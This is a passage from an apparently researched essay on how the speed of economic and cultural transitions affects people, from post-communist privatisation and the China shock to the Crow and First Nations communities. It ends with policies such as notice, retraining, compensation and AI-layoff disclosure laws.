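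A later study, published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017, avoided many of the problems with comparing countries by comparing towns within Russia, which had the same national government, currency and laws. Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, including Stuckler, King and McKee, studied towns that each depended on a single industry and asked residents about relatives who had lived there in the 1990s. Working-age men in towns that privatised quickly had a death rate about 13% higher than those in towns that privatised slowly.

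This is the best evidence that speed itself did harm. It may also fit Earle and Gehlbach's regional results, because a region contains many towns with a mixture of employers, so losing one factory matters less there. But the towns that privatised quickly may have had weaker factories to begin with, and the researchers relied on what people remembered two decades later.

### How the same countries can be both fast and slow

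By contrast, a review of 25 years of reform by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that countries that reformed early and quickly had shorter recessions than gradual reformers. The early, fast reformers also ended up with higher incomes, better institutions and higher scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education.

Much of the disagreement about whether rapid reform killed people or spared them harm in the same part of the world arises because the two sides count different countries as fast reformers.

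| Countries | In the account of the deaths | In the account of the recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Czech Republic, Slovenia, Croatia | Gradual | Rapid |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Rapid | Rapid |
| Russia | Rapid | Began rapidly, then stopped |

In their *Lancet* study, Stuckler and his colleagues looked at how fast governments privatised large firms. The Cato Institute used a broader index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which also covers prices, trade, banking and competition. Poland freed most of its prices and opened up to trade in 1990 but took years to sell its large state firms, so it was fast by Cato's measure and slow by Stuckler's. Critics of the *Lancet* study often miss this. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats an objection from *The Economist* that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. That is a good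 argument against blaming rapid reform in general, but it doesn't show that rapid privatisation was harmless.

The labels "rapid" and "gradual" are still questionable. The account of the deaths lists the Czech Republic as gradual, although the country gave away much of its industry through vouchers in the early 1990s. Male death rates fell there, so moving it to the rapid group would weaken the case against mass privatisation.

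The Baltic states are the most instructive case because both sides agree that their transitions were fast. Their male death rates rose steeply in the early 1990s, and 25 years later they were among the most successful of the former communist countries. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns the transition itself and the second its long-term outcome, which the men who died did not live to share.

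No one can be sure that rapid reform caused the later success, either. The countries that reformed fastest were mostly close to western Europe and hoped to join the European Union. The Cato Institute's own explanation is largely political. It argues that leaders who wanted to open up markets also tended to build good institutions, while those who preferred gradual reform often wanted time to enrich themselves from a half-reformed economy. If so, gradual reform did badly partly because of who ran it. An honest government that slowed a change to protect workers might get better results, but the post-communist countries offer few examples.

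China and Vietnam show that a gradual transition can go well, since both moved towards markets without the deep recession and rise in deaths that eastern Europe suffered. But both were poor farming countries whose ruling parties kept control throughout, so their experience does not show that a slower transition would have gone well in Russia.

### The China shock

Competition from Chinese imports badly damaged particular American towns. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that it accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, most economists expected cheap imports to do only modest harm to workers in rich countries, because they thought people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or places. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2016) called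 the adjustment "remarkably slow". Wages stayed low in the affected areas, and fewer people had or were looking for work.

Researchers have linked import competition to harms beyond work, including lower local tax revenue, more deaths from risky behaviour and more children in poverty. But the competition also lowered prices for everyone, including people in the affected towns.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) revisits these areas, using records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, the places that had faced the most competition had gained more jobs in other industries than they had lost in manufacturing, so they had recovered if recovery is measured only by the number of jobs.

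Former factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to have stopped working or taken a lower-paid job, and less likely to have moved away. Young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs filled nearly all the new positions, many of which were in shops, restaurants, schools and health care. Autor and colleagues write that the older workers "age in place" while the community changes around them. Some of the new jobs appear to involve serving residents who no longer work.

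This is very good evidence about who is harmed by a transition, but poor evidence about the effect of its speed. Areas that faced more Chinese competition went through a change that was both larger and faster, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and speed. Comparisons between countries don't help much either. Germany lost fewer jobs than the United States or Britain, but it also sold far more to China. In Japan, areas that specialised in industries with rapidly growing Chinese imports even gained jobs, partly because their factories used imported parts.

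The surprise may have mattered as much as the speed. Experts had expected little trouble, so a furniture worker in North Carolina had no good reason in 1999 to retrain or leave. If the same imports had arrived at the same rate after ten years of clear warnings, fewer young people would have entered the trade, and some older workers might have left it in time.

### How much the pace explains

Of the British, American and Russian evidence, only the study of Russian towns directly shows that the same change would have done less harm if it had come more slowly. The lack of other direct evidence doesn't show that speed is harmless, because almost none of the comparisons could have detected a difference in harm between faster and slower change.

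The clearest pattern is that people already in the trade suffered most, both when operators lost their jobs overnight and when weavers lost theirs over decades. A slow change spares people only if the young can see it coming and stay out of the trade. American farming shrank with less hardship partly because farmers' children took other work. Handloom weaving might have shrunk the same way if high pay had not attracted so many new weavers just before the collapse.

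A transition also has to be very slow for retirement to spare most workers a change of job. Only about an eighth of a trade's workers retire in five years, and about a quarter in ten. Doubling the time from five years to ten spares some people, but most of the others still have to find different work in mid-career. Slowing a change by a few years helps applicants for training, who can still choose another course, more than people who have already trained.

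People who had to change work fared much better when they could find other decent jobs. Young women could find them in most American cities in the 1920s and 1930s, but not where the Depression was worst. Weavers who became stocking knitters had decent work only briefly. Economists have also found that people who lose their jobs in a recession suffer more lasting damage to their earnings than people who lose them in better times. Pace probably matters most when jobs disappear faster than the rest of the economy can replace them, so a fast change in a booming economy may do less harm than a slow one in a slump.

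### What past transitions cannot show about AI

Most of these changes affected a small part of the economy. In a typical small city, about 2% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Handloom weavers were a much larger group, making up a tenth of working men, and those who moved to other trades pushed down pay there. If AI disrupted accountancy, law, design and programming in the same few years, many more people would compete for the remaining work.

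The dial telephone also could not do the work that replaced the jobs it eliminated, such as typing letters or serving lunch. AI systems can already write letters, draw plans and write software. Employers found new uses for young women's labour when it became available, but a firm with a new task could now give it to an AI system instead.

The post-communist countries changed almost everything at once, which makes them the closest parallel to a society that AI has transformed. But they were moving towards a kind of economy that already existed elsewhere. A Polish engineer in 1990 could look at West Germany to see roughly what engineers did there, what they earned and which languages they needed. No country has already been through the changes AI may bring, so people have no similar example to plan from.

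Historical examples may also lead us to overestimate how fast AI will spread. Dial telephones replaced switchboards overnight in small cities, but AT&T needed nearly a century to automate call switching across its whole network. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators' work was connected to almost everything else AT&T did, so the company had to reorganise before machines could replace them. An architect's work is similarly tied to clients, builders, planning officials and insurers. AI may help firms reorganise faster than AT&T did, but we can't tell from the company's history how much faster.

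## What sudden change does to a culture

Economists who study past transitions count jobs, wages and deaths, but these don't measure everything people can lose. When a trade disappears, its members lose an income, which a government could replace. They also lose a practice, which is an activity that people carry on together and judge by shared standards. Cohen's value conservatism is mainly about the loss of practices. People can also lose the concepts they use to judge how their lives are going. An architect who never wins a commission has failed by the standards of the profession, but if commissions no longer existed, the same architect could neither succeed nor fail by them.

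### When nothing counts as bravery

*Radical Hope* (2006), by the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, examines the loss of concepts among the Crow, a people of the American West who lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes to protect their hunting grounds. In the 1880s the herds disappeared, and the United States government pressed the Crow to settle on a reservation. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and he added, "After this nothing happened."

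Lear takes these words literally instead of treating them as a sign of depression. Crow warriors won honour by counting coups, feats such as planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor retells Lear's analogy. If the last buffalo is dead, a customer cannot get a buffalo burger, but she can still try to order one. If restaurants no longer exist, nothing she says counts as ordering. Similarly, a Crow man on the reservation could push a stick into the ground, but without wars between tribes, this could not count as a coup.

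The loss affected everyone, because war was part of every aspect of Crow life. Children took their names from famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed for success in battle. One Crow woman said afterwards, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

Lear thinks hope survived. Before the buffalo disappeared, Plenty Coups had reported a dream foretelling that the old life would end but that the Crow would come through if they learned from others, as the chickadee does in Crow tradition. Lear calls this hope radical because the Crow did not yet have concepts for the good future they hoped for. Acting on this hope, Plenty Coups led his people into farming, encouraged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories. Lear argues that courage survived too, in the broader sense of facing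 an uncertain future without illusions.

In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum curated by Nina Sanders, the first Crow curator of an exhibition there. At the celebrations, a tribal leader told Sanders that she had counted coups that day. Lear believes the concept had found a new life after a hundred years, but several generations of Crow had to live through the time in between.

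Lear asks what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was saying something true, without claiming to know what he did mean. His book is therefore better at describing a possible kind of loss than at proving that the Crow suffered it. Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses a life that has become impossible with one that no longer makes sense. Someone whose lover has died can still long for them, whereas someone who has fallen out of love can't see what the attraction was. A warrior who misses the old wars is like the bereaved lover, because his old life still makes sense to him. The historian Hoxie (1995), in *Parading through History*, also describes how the Crow persevered and adapted, and shows that a good deal happened after the buffalo went away.

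Charles Taylor points out that most people in modern societies have more to fall back on than the Crow had. If concert halls closed permanently, a violinist could still be a good parent, campaigner or churchgoer, because success in those roles has little to do with music. For the Crow, by contrast, being a father had meant teaching his sons to be warriors. Losing only architecture to AI would therefore be more like the violinist's loss. The Crow case becomes more relevant if AI overtakes people in most skilled activities within a few years. Mathematicians could go on writing proofs, but if AI had already answered every question they could think of, nothing they wrote would count as a discovery.

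### Can sudden wealth do harm?

The Crow lost their livelihood as well as their way of life, but the work of Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, suggests that a society made rich by AI could suffer similar distress. In *Suicide* (1897), he argued that human desires have no natural limit, and that people are content only when society gives them a settled idea of what someone in their position can hope for. Abrupt change upsets these expectations, and new ones take time to form. Durkheim called this lack of guiding norms anomie. He thought sudden prosperity could cause it as easily as ruin could, because newly rich people no longer know how much it is reasonable to want. As evidence, he noted that suicides rose in Italy as its economy grew after unification, while they were rare in poor regions such as Calabria.

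Later evidence mostly contradicts what he said about prosperity. Luo, Florence and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Business Cycles on US Suicide Rates, 1928–2007*, found that suicide rates generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. China is a harder test of his claim because few countries have grown rich so fast. Wang, Chan and Yip (2014), in *Suicide rates in China from 2002 to 2011*, put the average annual rate at 9.8 per 100,000 people, less than half the usual estimate for the late 1990s.

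One explanation for the decline in suicide in China is that many young women left villages where their families had controlled their lives. Durkheim's theory covers suicides under this kind of control. *Confucianism and Gender Ratios of Suicide in the World* explains that he contrasted anomic suicide with fatalistic suicide, which comes from oppressive rules. Sudden change can free people from such rules as well as take away rules they relied on.

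The rise in deaths after communism fits the other half of Durkheim's theory, about ruin, though poverty and alcohol could explain it without anomie. He may also have been right that sudden wealth leaves people unsure what to aim for. That could make many lives worse without changing the number of suicides.

### Steel axes

In the 1930s the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp lived among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, while missionaries were handing out steel axes. His article "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians" (1952) describes how the better tool upset relationships that had depended on stone axes.

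Only men made and owned stone axes. Women used them constantly, mostly to cut firewood, and had to borrow one from a male relative each time. The missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men too, so older men who kept away from the mission sometimes had to borrow from the women and young men who used to borrow from them. Steel axes also hurt trade. The stone came from quarries hundreds of miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners who met at yearly ceremonies, and a man with a steel axe had less reason to go. The Yir Yoront also had myths that explained which clan each kind of object belonged to, but none for the steel axe. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and he predicted that people would abandon their beliefs altogether.

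Lauriston Sharp was wrong about the Yir Yoront's beliefs. *Goods and Gods* describes the anthropologist John Taylor's 1968 visit to the Edward River mission, where some of the Yir Yoront and their neighbours had settled. Adults and children could still name the totems that linked them to their clans and land. Women still had to borrow axes from the men, who still owned them.

People had adapted their beliefs to the new goods. In one new myth, God tries to teach the ancestors to read, but they find it too hard, so they give back his books, pencils and guns and keep their spears. They also invented ceremonies. Families at the mission used to abandon any house in which someone had died, but when the government began to build houses too valuable to abandon, people developed a "house opening", with dancing and a feast, after which another family could move in. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw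 was a passing worry about getting a regular supply of European goods.

Still, the beliefs survived better than the community did. By 1988 Taylor was reporting widespread alcohol abuse, frequent violence and neglect of children and old people. He thought tradition had no remedy for these problems. People said of alcohol that they did not "have the story for that thing" yet. Taylor does not discuss the causes, so his account does not show how much the new goods contributed.

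Of these historical cases, the steel axe most resembles AI, because people wanted it and it worked better than what they had. A junior architect who can ask an AI system every question no longer has to ask a senior colleague. The junior may get better answers and more freedom, but the senior colleague loses some authority, and the two have less reason to talk. Taylor's findings suggest that people can invent new reasons to meet, as they did with house openings, if they have time.

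### Cultural continuity in British Columbia

Psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde tried to measure what happens to people when their culture loses its connection with its past. They argued that people take care of themselves partly because they feel they are the same person over time, and that a culture can strengthen or weaken this feeling. They tested this idea in First Nations communities, known as bands, in British Columbia, Canada. Canadian governments had outlawed these peoples' religious practices, suppressed their languages and taken many of their children to residential schools.

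Between 1987 and 1992, the suicide rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for everyone of that age in the province. Chandler and Lalonde looked for six signs that a band was preserving its culture or regaining control of its affairs. The table gives the yearly youth suicide rate per 100,000 in bands with and without each sign.

| Marker of cultural continuity | Bands with it | Bands without it |
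|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early claims to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural activities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Bands with none of the six markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* reports a similar pattern for 1993 to 2000. It adds two markers, a majority of women on the band council and local control of child services, and bands with all eight again had no youth suicides.

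These rates are based on small numbers. Chandler and Lalonde emphasise that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides in the first period. But there were only 97 youth suicides in total, and the average band had only about 90 young people. If the bands had been equal in size and every young person had faced the same risk, chance alone would have left about 119 bands without a suicide. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that some bands without suicides may have been lucky so far. They also write that over 90% of the suicides occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands, which cannot be right for the first period, because the 97 deaths were spread over 85 bands.

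Comparisons that combine many bands are more reliable. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, and the rate of 18.2 represents two deaths. At the average rate there would have been twelve. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but self-government may not be the cause either. A band with fewer troubles may find it easier to win self-government.

Poverty could also play a part. Chandler and Lalonde found almost no link between a band's poverty and its suicide rate, but rates in such small communities fluctuate so much that they could obscure a real link. Kumar and Tjepkema's *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)* compared First Nations adults aged 25 and over with non-Indigenous adults across Canada. Differences in income, employment, education, marital status and living on a reserve accounted for 78% of the First Nations adults' extra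 suicide risk.

Also, some of the markers probably do not measure culture. A band could count as controlling its fire service largely because it owned the fire-fighting equipment. Oster, Grier and colleagues suggest in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (2014) that the markers may partly measure self-determination, or how far a community runs its own affairs.

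Language is a better measure of culture. Oster and colleagues cite a later finding by Chandler and Lalonde that youth suicide was about one-sixth as common in bands where more than half the members knew an Indigenous language. Their own study of 31 First Nations in Alberta found less diabetes in communities where more people knew their Indigenous language, even after adjustment for social and economic differences. By contrast, *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* found no protection where parents thought their children valued their cultural identity. The British Columbia results therefore support local control at least as strongly as keeping old customs.

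### Conquest and choice

Outsiders had power over the people in all these cases, which greatly weakens any comparison with AI. Losing land, having children taken away and facing discrimination would harm people at any speed. The cases of the Crow and the First Nations of British Columbia therefore can't show that fast change is harmful in itself. This problem affects Lear's point about concepts less, because counting coup would have become impossible even if a peaceful agreement had ended the wars.

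Some cultures have taken up new technology quickly and flourished. The life the Crow lost was fairly new. Horses reached the northern Plains in the first half of the eighteenth century, and within a few generations people there had rebuilt hunting, war and trade around them. Around 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, completed a writing system for his language. Many Cherokee learned it within a few years, and in 1828 they started a newspaper that used it.

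After 1868 Japan acquired railways, a conscript army and a national school system within a generation. Its leaders chose what to copy, but they acted under threat from Western warships. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, lost their stipends and the right to wear swords in public, and some of them rebelled. A country's leaders can therefore choose how it changes while some of its people lose a way of life they never agreed to give up.

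Such cases show that a culture can survive rapid change if its members can decide how to use a new tool. But horses and writing helped people do things they already valued. A horse carried the hunter to the buffalo, but he still did the hunting, whereas AI can do an entire task that people take pride in.

### AI's effect on culture so far

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers preferred the stories written with AI's help, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the collection less varied.

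AI may also spread one culture's habits to others. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI model suggested words as they typed, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. The experiment was short and used a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how people will write after using AI for ten years. A model that knew more about Indian festivals might have the opposite effect.

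In music, AI has changed what people upload much more than what they listen to. The streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. Listeners may prefer music by people, but Deezer also labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low share.

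AI is also entering young people's friendships. A Gallup study, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. Most of those who had used AI as a companion have so far added it to their human friendships rather than replaced them. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

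## Whether notice, retraining and compensation let people plan again

Nobody can restore a lost craft or way of life, but governments and employers can give people warning, money and training when their work disappears. Notice gives people time, insurance provides an income, retraining helps them form a new plan, and a buy-out pays them for the plan they had to give up. Belic's standard was that compensation should let people plan again, which is harder than replacing lost pay.

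### Two months' warning

Since 1989, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act has required employers in the United States to give notice of large layoffs. They must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, with exceptions for natural disasters and business circumstances they could not foresee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*, the law covers most employers with 100 or more employees, and the department has no role in seeking damages for workers who got no notice, so they have to sue.

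Notice seems to help the people who get it. Many Swedish workers become entitled to longer notice when they turn 55, and *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares people on either side of that age. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, because job searches work better while people are still employed. They also did less work for their old employers once they knew they were leaving, but the gains seemed to outweigh this loss.

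Older American studies also found that workers who were warned tended to earn more afterwards. But employers often chose whether to give notice, and those that gave it may have had workers other firms were keen to hire. The Swedish comparison largely avoids this problem, and it also separates the effect of notice from that of severance pay, which often comes with it. Cederlöf and colleagues found that the benefits came entirely from the notice, while larger severance payments delayed people's return to work and did not raise their wages.

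Even this study can't show what would happen if a whole occupation got notice at once. A few extra months' notice gives one worker a head start, but if every architect in a city got the same notice, they would all apply for the same vacancies. People also learn little about the future of their occupation from a layoff notice. An architect who learns in March that her job will end in May knows when her salary will stop, but not whether any firm will need architects in ten years.

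Sixty days is also about a fortieth of the time it takes to train as an architect. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that advance notice could achieve much of what a tax on automation would, but they were considering notice of about five years.

### A second training

The United States has tried retraining on a large scale. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost their jobs to imports. According to Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), the programme paid for up to three years of training and extended unemployment benefits while people studied.

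To qualify, workers had to convince the Department of Labor that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Some of the department's investigators approved far more cases than others, and cases were assigned to them more or less by chance. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used this to compare similar workers who had been lucky or unlucky with their investigator. Over the following ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, but their yearly advantage shrank, and by the tenth year they were earning no more than the others.

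The gain may have faded because the new skills went out of date, or because workers who got no help eventually caught up. Either way, the programme helped people in their fifties a lot, since they might retire before the benefit ran out, whereas a 30-year-old would still have had decades of work ahead. Approved workers in the hardest-hit regions were also more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better prospects, which suggests that the help let some of them make new plans.

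Other evidence is less encouraging. Heinrich and Mueser (2016) reviewed American training programmes and found that those for displaced workers had little or no effect on earnings. Displaced workers usually earned good wages before, so they give up more by studying instead of taking the next job. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones to argue that Congress should let the programme expire. Those evaluations compared participants with other unemployed people who may already have had better prospects. Hyman's method deals with that problem better, so his result is the stronger evidence about this programme, though we can learn little from it about the short courses that governments more often pay for.

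Retraining can work very well if it is long and builds on what people already know. In *Changing Tracks* (2023), the economists Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato followed Danish workers whose injuries at work left them unable to do physical jobs. Some took degrees related to their old trades and later earned about 25% more than before the accident. But these workers retrained for desk jobs, which AI may disrupt before it disrupts manual work.

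Programmes can also help only the people who get onto them. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2022, and the Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers since. The programme never covered jobs lost to technology alone. The Century Foundation has proposed including them, with the department keeping a list of affected occupations. Such a list would be fairly easy to keep when a technology replaces a single occupation, such as telephone operators, but much harder with AI, which can take over part of almost any office job.

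### Insuring the person instead of the job

Under Denmark's system, known as flexicurity, employers can dismiss people fairly easily, but the state helps insure the people they dismiss. Members of an unemployment fund can receive up to 90% of their former pay for up to two years, and job centres offer training and expect people to look for work. In the late 2010s Denmark spent between 2% and 3% of its national income on benefits and training for the unemployed, roughly ten times the American share.

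The results are good by international standards. In 2023 the economist Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared people who lost their jobs in seven European countries. Danes and Swedes lost the least income, while losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer people there found another job. Flexicurity may not be the only reason, since Danes are also looking for work in a healthy economy.

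Danish unemployment benefits protect professionals less well than the 90% rate suggests, because payments are capped and a well-paid architect receives far less than 90% of their salary. Parliament can also change the terms, as it did in 2010 when it cut the benefit period from four years to two. For people who had counted on four years, this was the same kind of rule change that the benefits were supposed to help them get through.

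Swedish employers and unions run job security councils, which help people who lose their jobs. Employers fund the council for white-collar workers in private firms through a levy of about 0.3% of their wage bill. An adviser can meet people as soon as they get notice, while they still have a job, and help them look for work, retrain or start a business. A 2015 OECD review found that about 85% of Swedes who lost their jobs were back in work within a year. Many of them would have found work without the councils' help.

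Since 2022, Swedes who have worked for at least eight years have also been able to study for up to 44 weeks on up to 80% of their pay, subject to a cap, without losing their jobs first. An architect who expects to lose work can therefore start retraining while still employed, though 44 weeks is not long enough to enter most professions.

*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in 2005, points out that most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, which ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a time, so a worse job is easier to accept, though it doesn't lead to a better one. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to older workers, and a later study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers went back to work sooner and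 that the scheme paid for itself.

### Paying for the old plan

Workers have sometimes had enough bargaining power to win guarantees in return for accepting machines. In 1960 the union that represented dockworkers on the US Pacific coast agreed to stop resisting mechanisation. For decades its members had protected jobs with rules about how many men a gang needed and how much cargo a sling could carry. The union gave up many of these rules, and in return the shipping companies promised not to lay off any fully registered dockworker because of mechanisation. If machines left too little work, the companies would still pay the men for 35 hours a week. Those who had served 25 years could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65.

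The companies paid about $29 million over five and a half years and saved much more by handling cargo faster. The wage guarantee cost them less than expected because trade grew so much that the men always had enough work. In 1966 the companies and union divided the unspent money among the men. The agreement showed that workers would accept machines in return for security, but not what would have happened if the machines had quickly eliminated their work. It also did much less for junior and casual workers, who had no guarantee. Relations worsened as containers spread, and in 1971 the dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days.

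In 2007 the German government, the mining company and the union agreed to end hard-coal mining by 2018. Older miners retired early, younger ones trained for other work, and the last mine closed on time with hardly any compulsory dismissals. In eastern Germany, mines producing lignite, or brown coal, had shed most of their workers in the decade after reunification in 1990. The eastern miners fared much worse, but the pace of the closures was not the only difference, because the whole eastern economy was collapsing at the same time.

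A 2020 law requires Germany to stop burning coal for power by 2038 and provides payments to coal workers aged 58 and over until they reach their pensions. Lignite companies are due to receive about €4.35 billion, and the affected regions up to €40 billion for railways, research institutes and other investments. In 2022 the government and the energy company RWE brought the date for the western lignite fields forward to 2030. Workers there still had eight years' notice, but those who had planned to stay until 2038 had to change their plans. It is too early to judge how well the whole programme has worked.

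Only about 20,000 people worked in lignite, so the regional money alone comes to roughly €2 million per worker. On the same terms, helping one million office workers would cost €2 trillion, or nearly half of what Germany produces in a year. Most of the money is for the regions as a whole, so a scheme for individual workers would be cheaper. Both the dockers' and the coal agreements were affordable because the people who drew them up knew how many jobs were at stake. The dockers' union and employers kept a register of who was entitled to work, and the German government could count the mines and power stations, but no one has a similar list of the people whose jobs AI will change.

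### Telling people that AI took the job

Several American states now want employers to disclose when AI causes a layoff. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that in March 2025 New York added a question to the form that employers must file at least 90 days before a mass layoff. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and name the technology. After a year, according to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

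Yet employers blame AI fairly freely when they are not filling in this form. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that companies across the United States cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Some firms may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors with their efficiency, then be more careful on an official form. Others may not know whether AI was the cause. If an architects' practice buys design software, loses two clients and lets five people go, its owners might struggle to say which event led to which layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed by Giella, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

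California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that requires employers to state in layoff notices when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The law takes effect in July 2027 and also requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological layoffs. But as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes, workers will still get only 60 days' notice. Connecticut's version, which took effect in October 2026, also links layoff notices to AI and other technological change.

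New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI had affected their work. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), the reports would cover hiring and working hours as well as layoffs. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) gives the fine as $500 a day. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects the first reports in March 2027 if the governor signs the bill. She had not signed it by early September, when legislators were urging her to act (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

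These laws do little for someone about to lose a job, since knowing the reason doesn't replace the lost income. They may do more for people still choosing a career. If the figures showed that drafting jobs were disappearing at hundreds of firms, an 18-year-old could take that into account before starting a degree. The New York bill would be the most useful for this, because a firm that stops hiring juniors may never need to lay anyone off.

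Congress has so far produced only bills. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs. It went to committee in November 2025, House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and neither had become law by early December. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilot schemes could grow fast enough if many people lost their jobs at once.

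A bill from Senator Mark Kelly in the autumn of 2026 would tax technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to statements of support in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that same autumn, which would let people draw unemployment benefits for 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%. The extension would help in a general slump, but architects would get no extra weeks if AI ended their careers while overall unemployment stayed below 8.5%.

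### Whose choice was it?

Chinese courts have considered who should bear the cost when an employer replaces a worker with AI. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay, but he wanted more.

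Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. The company relied on this rule, but lost before an arbitration panel and two courts. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in April 2026, held that such changes are typically events like a merger or a relocation. It also found that the company's offer of other work at 40% less pay was not reasonable. Beijing's labour authorities published a similar case in December 2025, about a man who collected map data. The arbitrators reasoned that his employer had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk on to him.

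This reasoning also applies to employers who say they could not have given notice, because a company that decides to replace people with software knows about the decision before its workers do. In the United States, unforeseeable circumstances can excuse an employer from the WARN Act's notice requirement, but that excuse would be hard to use for a planned switch to AI.

The court rulings protect only people whose own employer chose to use AI. If Zhou's company had gone bankrupt because a rival used AI, the court could not have called the change voluntary. Freelancers have no employer to sue. The rulings also make dismissal more expensive without preventing it, and a company can avoid the expense by hiring fewer people.

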